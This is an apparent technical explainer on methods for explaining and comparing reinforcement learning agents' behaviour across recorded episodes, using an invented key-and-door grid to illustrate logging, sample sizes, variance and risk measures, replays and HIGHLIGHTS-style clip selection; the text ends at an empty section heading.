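# Methods for explaining and comparing the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents across episodes

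## What an agent's episodes record and what an explanation must show

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Its applications include video games, traffic lights and the emergency control of power grids. Training usually produces a neural network whose weights mean little to a human reader. An average score is easier to read, but it measures only how well the program did. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to show what the program does and why. To study a program across episodes, researchers record many complete runs, then look for how and why they differ.

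### The parts of an episode

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, gives the standard vocabulary. The agent is the learner and decision maker, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. One step later the agent receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment is in a new state.

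Farama's *Door Key*, a small grid world for testing agents, illustrates these terms. The agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. Five actions have an effect: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up an object, and toggle (which opens the door). The state is the full arrangement of the grid, including where the key lies and whether the door is locked. The agent receives only an observation, which consists of a seven-by-seven patch of tiles and the direction it faces. Three numbers describe each tile: the type of object on it, its colour, and whether a door there is open, closed or locked. The only reward comes at the end of the episode, and it is 0 for failure or 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit) for success, so faster successes earn more.

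A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses. Formally, it assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. An agent with a partial view must work from its observations instead. The return is the total of the rewards still to come, often with a discount that makes distant rewards count for less. The Q-value of an action is the return to expect if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

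q(s, a) = E[ Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a ]

Here Gₜ is the return from step t, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes, weighted by their probability. Many agents learn estimates of these values, and the estimates can be wrong. State importance, the gap between the highest and lowest Q-value in a state, is one guide to which moments are worth showing to a person.

An episode, also called a rollout, is one complete run from a starting state to an end such as reaching the goal or hitting the step limit. Its record is the trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂ and so on. A segment is a stretch of consecutive steps within a trajectory. If the agent sees only part of the state, the record should also include its observations, since the states alone do not show what the agent could see.

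### An invented example

Suppose someone has trained an agent on a key-and-door grid and recorded 100 episodes. The grid and its numbers are invented. The grid has a near room, where the agent always starts, and a far room at the end of a passage. A locked door separates both rooms from the goal. The short route stays in the near room to collect the key and open the door, then goes to the goal. The long route passes through the far room. The step limit is 50 and the reward follows Farama's formula. The agent draws each action at random from its policy's probabilities, and nothing else is random once the layout is set.

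| Invented episodes | Door | Key starts in | What happens | Steps | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | blue | near room | success by the short route | 12 | 0.784 |
| 20 | blue | near room | success by the long route | 28 | 0.496 |
| 5 | red | far room | success by the long route | 28 | 0.496 |
| 15 | red | far room | circling until the limit | 50 | 0 |

The success rate is 85% and the mean reward is about 0.59. An agent that never circled and reached the goal every time in 22 or 23 steps would have almost the same mean reward. Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, raise the related objection that cumulative reward mostly reflects good behaviour under training conditions and gives little insight into behaviour under unusual ones.

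Even success and failure are coarse labels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) separates outcome consistency (whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way) from trajectory consistency (whether the agent goes about them the same way). In the invented grid, a short success and a long success have the same outcome but different trajectories. The compendium also splits trajectory consistency into how often each type of action occurs and the order in which the actions come. Order matters in practice because it affects the state an agent leaves behind if someone interrupts it halfway.

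### Why a sequence needs its own explanation

An agent's actions change what comes next, unlike the answers of a program that labels photographs one at a time. The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, explains that an action may affect the next situation and, through it, all later rewards. It names this delayed reward and trial-and-error search as the two most important distinguishing features of reinforcement learning.

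In an invented 50-step episode that ends in failure, the agent turns left at step 40. An explanation of that decision might correctly point to the wall ahead, but it would leave out why the agent is still in the near room without the key. The decision that led to the failure may have come at step 3, when the agent went past the entrance to the passage. The rewards don't identify that step, because all 50 are zero.

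Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, showed how early runs can diverge. They recorded 60,000 trajectories of language-model agents repairing software and compared runs of the same agent on the same task. For one agent, the median first difference between two runs was at the fifth token (a word or piece of a word), about 0.5% of the way through. In one pair, the text was identical for 93 tokens, then one run looked for the relevant code in a single file while the other searched a whole directory. The first run patched the wrong place, and the second produced a working repair.

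Bjarnason and colleagues hold that the early difference compounded and led to the opposite outcomes. This is plausible, since everything a language model writes depends on the text before it, but two runs are too few to establish it. Small random differences could also arise at every later token, and the broad search might fail on another try. Measuring how much the early choice affected the outcome would require many continuations from each branch.

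A single trajectory may also fail to show the behaviour that needs explaining. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical music recommender that plays "The Final Countdown" in answer to 10% of requests. The song is a reasonable choice each time, so only its frequency needs explaining, and that can't be seen in any single decision. An explanation of the whole policy would cover everything else the recommender does, making the fault hard to find.

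They want to explain a behaviour, meaning a pattern of action that a person can name, such as circling. In their account, a behaviour recurs across episodes, comes in degrees, and concerns only some situations or some parts of an action. They measure it with a number, m(π), that rises as the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For the invented agent, m might be the average probability of turning instead of moving forward, over a fixed set of observations from the mouth of the passage. Computing this average requires no new episodes. It measures the agent's tendency to turn but not how often turning ends in failure, which depends on the layouts the agent meets.

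### Where differences between episodes come from

Altmann and colleagues write the starting state as a draw from a distribution μ, the environment's response as a transition probability P, and the agent's choice as a probability π. Multiplied together, these give the probability of the states and actions in a trajectory:

μ(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × P(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁, a₁) × …

Two episodes of one trained agent can therefore differ because they started differently, because the environment responded differently to the same action, or because the policy drew a different action in the same state. In the invented grid, the starting layouts vary and the policy is random, but the transitions are deterministic. Sutton and Barto's textbook gives an example of random transitions. When a recycling robot searches for cans while its battery charge is high, the charge stays high with some fixed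 probability and otherwise drops to low.

Randomness in the policy can change results substantially. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one model scored 0.80 and 0.10 on two attempts at the same expense claim. Bjarnason and colleagues removed the random choice by having their models pick the most probable token every time, and runs still diverged, though later. They point to rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers batch requests. A small network run on one machine is more likely to repeat episodes exactly, but whoever records them should check.

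Training the same algorithm twice from different random seeds (the numbers that fix its random draws) produces two agents, each with its own policy. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) therefore measure variability across training runs separately from variability across rollouts of a fixed policy in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likens the variation among agents from one algorithm to nature and nurture, and presents it alongside data from ten rats learning a water maze.

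Confusing the two kinds of variation leads to false conclusions about training. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reward objectives, with three seeds for each. Its measure of behavioural dependence was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 under a reward for accuracy, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 under a reward for faithfulness. Anyone who had trained only the second accuracy run would have reported an effect with the opposite sign from the other two. Three seeds are few, but enough to show that a single run cannot support a claim about what a reward does. Similarly, the 100 invented episodes describe one agent, so they provide no evidence about how agents trained from other seeds would handle a key in the far room.

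### Two questions and three kinds of cause

Any method for explaining an agent across episodes can be judged on whether it shows how the episodes differ and whether it supports a claim about what caused the difference. Sorting the invented episodes by length separates the short successes, the long successes and the failures at once, but it doesn't support any claim about why they differ.

The "cause" of an agent's behaviour can refer to three things: the situation (the layout, the events of the episode and what was in view), what the network does with the observation it receives, or the experience and rewards that shaped the network in training. A single failure can have a cause of each kind. For example, the key may have been out of sight, the network may have kept no memory of where it had already looked, and training may have rarely placed a key in the far room. Evidence for one of these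 causes is not evidence for the others. An experiment could prove that a distant key brings on the circling without showing how the network produces it or how training contributed.

Rachum and colleagues begin with three reasons one might suspect for an agent's failure, which cut across these kinds: it had too little information about the environment, it faced a situation unlike those in training, or its incentives made the bad behaviour inevitable. The available tools are more specialised. *SPOTting the Future* (2026) describes feature-level methods, which look for the parts of the input that most influence a decision, and dataset-level methods, which measure how training data influenced the policy. It also lists state-level methods, which pick out important moments in a trajectory, and model-level methods, which build a structured account of the policy or the environment. Feature-level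 and dataset-level results are not interchangeable, because the former concern the computation and the latter concern training.

The answer also depends on the comparison. Rachum and colleagues follow a long line of work in philosophy and psychology which holds that people ask why one thing happened *rather than another*, and that a good answer cites something present in one case and absent in the other. The 15 invented failures differ from the 80 blue-door episodes in having a red door and a distant key. Failure occurs in 75% of the episodes with both features and in none of the episodes with neither. Because the two features always occur together, analysing which episodes failed cannot show whether the colour, the distance or the combination is responsible. That requires an intervention, which means changing one factor on purpose while holding the rest fixed. Here, it would mean running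 new episodes with a red door and a near key, or a blue door and a far one.

The five red-door episodes that succeeded had the same door colour and key position as these 15 failures, so neither can explain the difference in outcome. The invented grid has no other randomness, so the difference must come from the actions the policy happened to sample. "Why did it fail?" therefore has two correct answers for the same episode, depending on which episodes it is compared with. If a method does not state its comparison, readers have to guess which answer it has given.

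### Where trajectory methods sit in the field

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they explain and how. It counts 176 works that explain a policy, 90 that explain a single action and only 13 that explain a particular sequence of interactions. Saulières suspects that this imbalance comes from work on classifiers, where researchers usually choose between explaining one decision and explaining the whole model.

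The figure of 13 is too low as a count of the methods available to someone with recorded episodes, because many methods that Saulières classifies under policies use trajectories as input, or can do so.

| Target in the survey | Group | Works | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Summaries by sequences | 13 | a few selected stretches of behaviour |
| Policy | Policy comparison | 2 | situations where two agents differ |
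| Policy | Latent space visualisation | 3 | a map of the network's internal representations |
| Policy | State clustering | 8 | groups of similar states |
| Policy | Graphs as surrogate models | 9 | abstract states and the transitions between them |
| Sequence | Counterfactual sequences | 6 | an alternative run in which some actions differ |
| Sequence | Important elements | 4 | the steps, states or actions that mattered most |

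The three remaining sequence-level works make parts of the environment's description readable, for instance by expressing actions as symbols with preconditions and effects.

Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys and found much the same imbalance: 192 papers on policies, 105 on actions and 11 on trajectories. One of the three was an earlier version of Saulières's survey, so this is not independent confirmation. They also counted 17 papers on how learning shaped the policy, a category that Saulières's scheme lacks. Saulières places some of this kind of work, which looks for the states that most affected training, among the policy summaries.

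Counting papers does not help in choosing a method. Of the 238 works that Saulières places squarely within the field, 55 compare their explanations with another method's, so for most pairs of methods, nobody has tried both on the same agent.

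## Recording enough episodes and measuring how much they vary

The recorded data limit every later step of the analysis. Actions and rewards alone don't show how close the agent came to choosing a different action, and five episodes may not include the failure that needs explaining.

### What to log at each step

| Item | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|
| State | checking what was true in the environment, including what the agent could not see |
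| Observation | telling a lack of information from a poor choice |
| Action chosen and action carried out | telling the agent's decisions from interference by the environment |
| Action probabilities | finding near-ties, where another random draw would have changed the episode |
| Q-values, if the agent estimates them | computing state importance |
| Reward, and the reason the episode ended | computing returns and telling finished tasks from time-outs |
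| Random seeds | regenerating the episode |
| Restorable simulator state | restarting from the middle with one thing changed |

*Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that records episodes while an agent runs. Its standard record holds observations, actions, rewards and flags that mark the end of an episode. The Farama Foundation's *Dataset Standards* does not list action probabilities, Q-values or simulator state as fields, so users who want them must put them in an optional dictionary of extra information.

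Minari has separate flags for termination, when the task ends, and truncation, when a time limit or other outside condition cuts the episode off. *Physical AI* (2026) warns against treating a truncated episode as a finished task. In the invented grid, all 15 failures are truncations. They last 50 steps only because that is the limit, and the agent might have reached the goal at step 60 in some of them. If the limit were 100 and the agent kept circling in those episodes, the mean length would rise from 21.7 to 29.2 steps without any change in the policy.

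One episode can depend on several random seeds. Minari stores the seed used to reset the environment, but Younis and colleagues point out that regenerating an episode also requires seeding the policy's own randomness. For the invented agent, reusing only the environment's seed would recreate the red door and the distant key, but the agent would draw new actions and might succeed this time. The same policy can also follow different trajectories under different versions of a physics simulator, so Minari stores the environment's specification, any wrappers (code that alters how the environment behaves) and, if the creator supplies them, the package versions.

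Researchers can use saved simulator states to recover data they didn't log. robomimic's *robosuite Datasets* describes robot recordings that contain only raw simulator states and actions, from which users later extract camera images, other observations and rewards. Researchers should check whether their saved states include the random-number generator. In the Atari wrapper that *Atari Environments* documents, the function that copies the game's state omits the generator by default, so random events may differ when a game is restored from that copy.

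Atari environments can override the agent's chosen action. By default, they have a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*. Unless the log records both the chosen and the executed action, an analyst may explain a decision the agent never made.

*Physical AI* also recommends giving every episode a stable identifier and a link to the policy version that produced it. Segments cut from an episode should keep its identifier so analysts can trace them back to the full trajectory.

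### Which episodes to record

The starting states can come from normal use, an evenly spaced grid, or a search for something particular, and this choice determines what a reported frequency means.

Sampling from normal use means drawing each starting state in proportion to how often the agent will meet it in operation. If the 100 invented episodes were sampled this way, their 15% failure rate estimates how often the agent fails in normal use.

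A grid covers chosen combinations evenly, however rare they are. With 50 blue-door, near-key starts and 50 red-door, far-key starts, the same invented agent would fail in about 37.5% of episodes. Weighting each kind of start by its share of normal use recovers the original figure:

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15

This correction works only if the analyst knows those shares. But the grid includes 50 red-door episodes instead of 20, which gives a better estimate of how often the agent fails in them. A full grid would also include red doors with near keys and blue doors with far keys, which are missing from the invented sample.

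A search for starting states that lead to a chosen result, such as failure, can also supply clips to watch. Twenty failures found this way prove that the agent can fail from those states, but they don't show how often it fails in normal use, because the search selected them for being failures.

Searching also introduces bias when the results are noisy. *Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019) explains that the highest of many variable scores tends to overstate the quality of the model that produced it, and that picking by maximum favours erratic models. The same problem affects the choice of which trained policy to study. *NFQ2.0* (2025), a study of balancing a pole on a cart, found that the policy with the best single evaluation episode was not necessarily the best policy. It recommends testing the leading candidates again at greater length. Episodes used to select a policy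 or a starting state should not also be used to estimate its failure rate.

Repeating the same start several times shows how much of the variation comes from the start and how much from later chance. Chan and colleagues suggest holding one source of randomness fixed while another varies. In the invented sample, the variance of failure (counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0) is 0.1275. Differences between the two kinds of start account for 0.09 of it, or 71%. The other 29% comes from the policy's random actions in red-door episodes.

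### How many episodes are enough

If each episode fails independently with probability p, then n episodes contain no failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For the invented agent, taking 15% as the true rate, five random episodes contain no failure with probability 0.85⁵, or about 0.44. Someone who watched five would have a 44% chance of seeing only successes. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the number of episodes must satisfy

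n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

This gives 19 episodes for a failure that occurs in 15% of episodes and 299 for one that occurs in 1%. Published evaluations often use fewer than 299. Chan and colleagues ran 30 rollouts of each policy in their robot-control tests, Clary and colleagues played 100 games with each model, and Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, ran 256 rollouts. A 1% failure would appear at least once in 26% of samples of 30 episodes, 63% of samples of 100 and 92% of samples of 256.

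Estimating how often a failure happens takes more episodes than seeing it once. For k failures in n episodes, with p̂ = k/n, the Wilson interval gives a 95% range for the true rate:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Fifteen failures in 100 episodes give a range of about 9% to 23% for the true failure rate. Sixty in 400 would narrow it to about 12% to 19%, so recording four times as many episodes roughly halves the width of the range. Even 100 episodes with no failures would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

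All these figures apply only if the episodes are independent and drawn from the population of interest. In the invented grid, repeating an episode that starts with a blue door a hundred times would produce no failures, but it would not show how the agent behaves with red doors.

### Measuring spread and the worst cases

The invented episodes have a mean length of 21.7 steps and a median of 12. The 25th percentile is 12 steps and the 75th is 28, so the interquartile range, the difference between the two, is 16 steps.

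Means are misleading in the same way for real agents. Clary and colleagues trained ten models with each of three algorithms on each of five Atari games. On Q\*bert, the distribution of scores for the models trained with a2c had two peaks. The overall mean was 2,425, one of the least common scores, yet its standard error was only 54. A standard error measures how precisely the mean is known, and it shrinks as the sample grows, even when scores vary widely between episodes.

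Chan and colleagues measure spread across rollouts of a fixed policy with the interquartile range, which does not assume a bell-shaped distribution. It ignores the extremes, however. If all 15 invented failures had instead been 28-step successes, the interquartile range of length would still be 16. They therefore add a measure of risk from finance, the conditional value at risk, which is the average return in the worst cases:

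CVaR_α(X) = E[ X | X ≤ VaR_α(X) ]

Here X is the return of an episode and VaR_α is its α-quantile, the value that marks off the lowest fraction α of returns. The invented agent's worst 10% of episodes have an average return of 0, compared with 0.594 for all 100 episodes.

Ties can change the result. The worst 20 invented episodes are the 15 failures and five of the 28-step successes, with an average of 0.124. Applied literally, the formula includes all 25 successes tied at 0.496 and gives 0.31. A report should therefore state the fraction and how it handled ties. Small samples are also a problem, since the worst tenth of 30 rollouts is only three.

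In Chan and colleagues' robot-control tests, the algorithms SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training, but their final policies did relatively poorly on both spread and risk. Choosing an algorithm by its median score could therefore result in less consistent behaviour.

Flageat and colleagues build this trade-off into a single score. They imagine a robot that cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of days and burns the eggs on the rest, and another that always cooks a decent one. Both have the same mean return. To separate such policies, they subtract a penalty for spread from the mean:

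LCB = mean return − α × MAD, where MAD = median( |R − median(R)| )

R stands for the returns of the rollouts, and the user picks the weight α. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is a poor choice for this example because it can miss any failure that affects fewer than half of the episodes. For the invented agent, 60 of the 100 episodes have the median return, so the MAD is 0 and the penalty is 0 for every α.

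Their experiments also show how much the comparison depends on the weight α. On a simulated four-legged robot with random starting positions, SAC had a mean return of 7,269 and a MAD of 1.70, while an evolutionary method had a mean of 5,306 and a MAD of 0.31. With α at 2,000, the evolutionary method scored higher, at 4,627 compared with 3,646 for SAC. Few users would give up almost 2,000 points of return to reduce a typical deviation that was already less than two. The case for the evolutionary method is better when the robot's actions are noisy, because SAC's MAD was then 119 and the evolutionary method's was 0.87.

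### Variation between training runs

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much training runs differ on 59 simulated robot-control tasks. They trained two widely used algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each task. They measured each run's performance by its average return over all training episodes, including the poor early ones, so a run can score low because it learned slowly, even if its final policy is good.

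They measure variation as the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs, as a percentage of the task's full range of returns:

(95th percentile − 5th percentile) ÷ (maximum − minimum) × 100%

They prefer this to the standard deviation because the results were often lopsided or had two peaks. A statistical test rejected a bell-shaped distribution for about two thirds of them. On one pendulum task, 30% of the PPO runs failed with returns near zero, and all of these fell outside one standard deviation of the mean. For the invented episodes, the range within one standard deviation of the mean is 0.32 to 0.87, which also excludes every failure and extends beyond the best return of 0.784.

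Tanaka and Mahmood draw the learning curve of every run and highlight the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of performance. The usual graph averages all runs at each time step, which can produce a curve that no run followed. On a task in which a simulated walker must stand up, their curves show PPO runs with returns from about 200 to 900.

SAC generally varied less than PPO across the 59 tasks. A further comparison on 48 of these tasks added TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, which learn a model of the environment and use it to plan. The ranges below exclude tasks on which any of the four algorithms did badly even in its near-best runs, which leaves 21 tasks.

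| Algorithm | Training steps | Median performance, 48 tasks | 5th–95th percentile range, whole run | Same range, last 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 28.9% | 29.3% | 33.4% |
| SAC | 1 million | 26.4% | 19.9% | 25.3% |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 39.8% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 40.7% | 18.2% | 17.5% |

The last column largely excludes early learning. It still shows wide differences between runs, so slow starts cannot account for all of the variation. Even TD-MPC exceeded 5%, the level Tanaka and Mahmood treat as reasonable and the largest value in their experiments with ordinary supervised learning. They also found that normalising the signals inside the network reduced the variation for PPO but mostly not for SAC. On five Atari games, Rainbow scored far higher than the older algorithm DQN but varied about as much.

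Pooling episodes from several runs can hide where the variation comes from. Clary and colleagues found two peaks in the scores of individual a2c models on Q\*bert, so an explanation of one of these models must account for two kinds of episode from the same policy. On Space Invaders, the two peaks appeared only when they combined models from different seeds, so the variation in the pooled scores mostly reflects differences between policies.

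The two sources of variation also call for different remedies. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* splits the uncertainty of an average into two parts. With N training runs and M episodes from each, the variance of the average is

σ²(between runs) ÷ N + σ²(between episodes) ÷ (N × M)

More episodes shrink only the part on the right. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) used ten runs of ten episodes each and found that going to 100 episodes brought only minor gains. That result applies to comparing algorithms. Explaining one trained agent does benefit from more episodes, but not from more training runs, which add no information about that agent.

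Performance also varies within a single training run, as the policy changes. *RLInspect* (Kalra, Singh and Jose, 2024) presents a tool that plots these changes using the states visited, the actions, the network's gradients (the signals that adjust its weights) and the rewards. The researchers look beyond reward because it can appear to rise while the model gets worse. One of their measures, action confidence, turns Q-values into probabilities and subtracts their entropy (a measure of how evenly they are spread) from 1. A score of 0 means all actions are equally likely.

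Confidence depends on the scale of the Q-values, which settle at finite numbers. It therefore does not always approach 1 as a well-behaved agent finishes training, although Kalra and colleagues argue that it does. In the invented grid, where returns lie between 0 and 1, confidence would be only about 0.07 even if one action had a Q-value of 1 and the other four had 0. Logged action probabilities avoid this problem because they describe how the agent actually chooses.

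Kalra and colleagues demonstrate the tool on an agent learning to balance a pole. Confidence began to fall at about episode 650, and the gradients almost vanished between episodes 666 and 672. They attribute the drop in performance to the vanishing gradients. The timing supports this only weakly, because confidence began to fall first and they show only one training run.

The tool also removes outliers before it analyses rewards. This may smooth a training curve, but it is risky with episodes of a finished policy. A common rule discards values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges below the 25th percentile. It would delete all 15 failures from the invented returns and raise the mean from 0.59 to 0.70.

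### What the statistics leave out

Twenty-five of the invented episodes last 28 steps and have a return of 0.496. In 20 of them the key was in the near room, so the trip to the far room was a detour. In the other five the key was in the far room, so the trip was necessary. Statistics based only on length and return cannot distinguish the detours from the necessary trips, and an interquartile range of 16 steps does not show that the agent visited another room.

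Flageat and colleagues make a similar point about their kitchen robot. If it takes a different path to fetch the ingredients each morning, the breakfast may be equally good, but a person who expects the usual path could be at risk. They therefore also measure how much behaviour varies, using features such as the average time each foot of a walking robot touches the ground. A large spread in foot contact is a sign that the gait changes between episodes, but it does not show whether the robot limped, hopped or fell over, or why.

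## Watching replays and choosing video clips

Watching an episode can show things that its length and return don't, such as whether a trip to the far room in the invented grid was a detour. But watching every episode takes time, and a video may show something quite different from what the agent observed.

### What a video shows and hides

Rendering turns each recorded state into an image, and a replay shows the images in order. The rendering program usually has access to the whole state. If the invented agent has the seven-by-seven view of *Door Key*, a viewer may see the key in the far room when the agent can't. The agent's circling then looks foolish to the viewer, even if the key never came into the agent's view.

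In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) studied agents that play Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a road and then jumps across a river on logs. The video shows the whole board, but the agent receives only four features, which give the nearby object in each direction as a car, a log, water, a lily pad, the border or nothing. It has no information about how fast the logs move, so a jump that looks careless on screen may have been reasonable given those features.

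A video can also leave out information that the agent used. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020) studied Pac-Man agents that received the last four frames together, which let the network detect movement. A viewer who pauses the video on one frame has less information than the agent had. Memory is even harder to see, because an image of the environment doesn't show what an agent has stored from earlier steps.

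The format of the observation matters too. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026), a suite of more than 360 game tasks for language-model agents, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the survival game Craftax in three formats. The model earned 11.4% of the maximum reward with a grid of text symbols, 3.7% with images and 0.3% with a written list of cells and coordinates. Each figure is an average of only five episodes, but the gap is large. The symbol grid also loses some detail, because grass and path share a symbol and a creature hides the ground beneath it. Someone who watches the image version can't tell which of these details reached the agent.

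Editing a video can change what people see. The Atari version of Pac-Man does not draw every object in every frame, so the raw video flickers. Huber and colleagues reduced the flicker by merging each frame with the one before it, which sometimes made red pellets show through blue ghosts. Their agents also chose an action only once every four frames, so most frames show an earlier decision still being carried out. A replay is easier to interpret if it shows the agent's observation beside the full scene and marks the frames on which the agent made a decision.

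### Replays with the agent's data alongside

A replay can show the other logged items next to each frame, including the chosen action, the action probabilities or Q-values, and the reward. For language-model agents, it can also include the text the model wrote before acting. GlyphBench's viewer lines up the observation, this written reasoning, the action, the reward and, for agents that keep notes, their stored plans, landmarks and lessons from earlier in the game. In GlyphBench, repeating the same actions with the same seed reproduces an episode exactly, including its random events.

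This alignment helps locate a mistake. If a door is open in the observation but the model writes that it is locked, the model misread its input. If the model describes the door correctly but the agent then walks into a wall, the error came after the model read the observation. If the door does not appear in the observation, the agent lacked the information.

The written reasoning is still weak evidence of why the model acted. It comes before the action and may influence it, but the model may not have acted for the reason it gave, even if that reason is sensible. Testing this would require changing the text and checking whether the action changes. Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe replay as a way to form hypotheses from changes in average return. For example, they found that Qwen3.8-27B finished episodes in 23.9 turns on average, compared with 72.8 for the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. They suggest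 that the weaker model spends longer repeating unproductive actions, a hypothesis that researchers could check by watching replays.

### After-action review

People who watch a replay without a plan tend to notice whatever is most dramatic. After-action review, which the U.S. Army developed in the 1970s to assess human decisions, is more structured. The reviewer asks what was supposed to happen, what happened, and why. *Why did my AI agent lose?*, by Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, adapts this procedure to reinforcement learning agents. The reviewer starts with the whole episode, picks out decisions that deserve attention, and then examines the agent's calculations behind them.

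They demonstrate the procedure on a custom game built with the StarCraft 2 engine. Two AI players buy troops for a top lane and a bottom lane at up to 40 decision points. For each possible purchase, the agent estimates the probability that it will win. A timeline next to the replay shows these estimates, the health of each base and the size of the forces.

In the demonstration, an imaginary reviewer named Jane investigates a real agent's loss:

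1. The timeline shows that the agent's base in the bottom lane began to lose health at decision 13, and that the enemy began building an advantage there at around decision 11.
2. At decision 11, the agent had predicted that the enemy would buy a single unit, an Immortal. The enemy bought nine Marines.
3. Before watching decision 12, Jane writes down that the agent should respond in the bottom lane.
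4. The replay shows that it bought troops for the top lane instead.
5. Jane opens the agent's calculations and finds that it gave most of its options a 98% to 99% chance of winning. She concludes that it underestimated the threat.

Jane already knows that the agent lost, so almost any move can look like the mistake. If she writes her prediction first, she at least has a record that the move surprised her before she saw its consequences.

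Her explanation is still a hypothesis, because the agent might have lost even without the top-lane purchase. To test it, she would have to restart the game at decision 12, buy troops for the bottom lane instead and play on, preferably several times. Tabatabai and colleagues report that, in earlier studies, a simpler version helped people understand agents and find more bugs, but they offer only this demonstration for the expanded version.

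### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips

Reviewing one game this closely takes a while, and 100 games would take far longer. A policy summary saves time by showing a few short clips from many episodes. Saulières also includes summaries of other kinds under this heading, such as a list of landmarks that the agent tries to reach. The best-known method for choosing clips comes from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*. It ranks states by state importance:

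I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Importance is high when, by the agent's own estimates, the choice of action makes a big difference to future reward.

The algorithm works while the agent plays. With the settings from the original experiments, it runs as follows:

1. The program keeps a rolling record of the last 40 states and actions.
2. At each step it calculates the importance of the current state.
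3. If the summary holds fewer than five clips, the state earns a place. Otherwise, it must be more important than the least important state in the summary, which it then replaces.
4. Ten steps later, the program saves the rolling record as a clip. The clip contains 29 states before the important one, the state itself and ten states after it.
5. The program ignores the 50 states that follow a selection, so that clips do not overlap, and stops after 50 games.

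The 50-step gap can make the program miss more important states. If it selects a state of importance 6, it skips a state of importance 14 that comes 20 steps later. Someone with recorded episodes can avoid this by first sorting all the states by importance and then selecting from the top, as Huber and colleagues did. The settings also need to fit the episode length. Most of the invented episodes last 12 steps, so a 40-state clip would be longer than the episode.

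Returns in the invented grid lie between 0 and 1, so the next example uses an invented maze game with larger scores. The agent can move in four directions.

| Invented state | Q-values of the four moves | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| A ghost is close behind | 20, 18, 17, 6 | 14 |
| A power pellet is within reach | 24, 20, 19, 18 | 6 |
| An empty corridor | 15.5, 15.3, 15.2, 15 | 0.5 |

When there is room for two clips, HIGHLIGHTS shows the ones with the ghost and the pellet. It leaves out the corridor clip because all four moves there lead to nearly the same expected score.

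If the most important states are all ghost chases, the summary may show five similar chases. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary instead of the least important one. Suppose the summary holds the ghost state (importance 14) and the corridor state (0.5), and the agent reaches the pellet state (6). The original algorithm replaces the corridor state. The variant does the same if its similarity measure rates the pellet state as closer to the corridor state. If the pellet state is closer to the ghost state, the variant leaves it out because 6 is lower than 14. The summary then covers a wider range of situations but omits a state more important than the corridor state.

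### Why importance can miss circling

In the invented failures, the agent circles in the near room until it reaches the 50-step limit. By step 40 it has ten steps left, too few to fetch the key from the far room, open the door and reach the goal. Every action then has a true Q-value of 0, so the state's importance is also 0. Ranking steps by importance therefore puts these last, although they are the most obvious part of the failure.

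The true Q-values at the mouth of the passage, where the failure may have begun, would differ by 0.496 if entering always led to a 28-step success and going past always led to circling. But HIGHLIGHTS uses the agent's estimates of these values. The agent fails in 75% of episodes with a distant key, which suggests that its estimates do not reflect this difference. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a weak agent may not recognise the states that people would consider important. Even if HIGHLIGHTS selected this moment, the clip would end ten steps later, so the viewer would see some turning but wouldn't learn that it continued until the limit.

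The StarCraft 2 game has the same problem. At decision 12, which Jane blamed for the loss, most options had almost equal estimates. At decision 13, two purchases that differed by one Marine had estimated chances of winning of 98.7% and 0.5%. Decision 13 would rank higher by importance, but Jane suspected that the gap came from an error in the network that predicts the next state. A large gap can therefore indicate either a critical moment or a faulty estimate.

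Importance also depends on the worst action, which the agent may never consider taking. Huber and colleagues had this problem with an Atari version of Pac-Man that has nine actions, some of them nearly interchangeable. Two of their three agents clearly avoided certain actions, so the Q-values of those actions may have been arbitrary. The researchers instead measured importance as the gap between the best and second-best Q-values. In the invented maze game, this reverses the ranking, since the gap is 2 for the ghost and 4 for the pellet. Both measures are reasonable, so anyone presenting a summary should state which one they used.

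### The Pac-Man experiments

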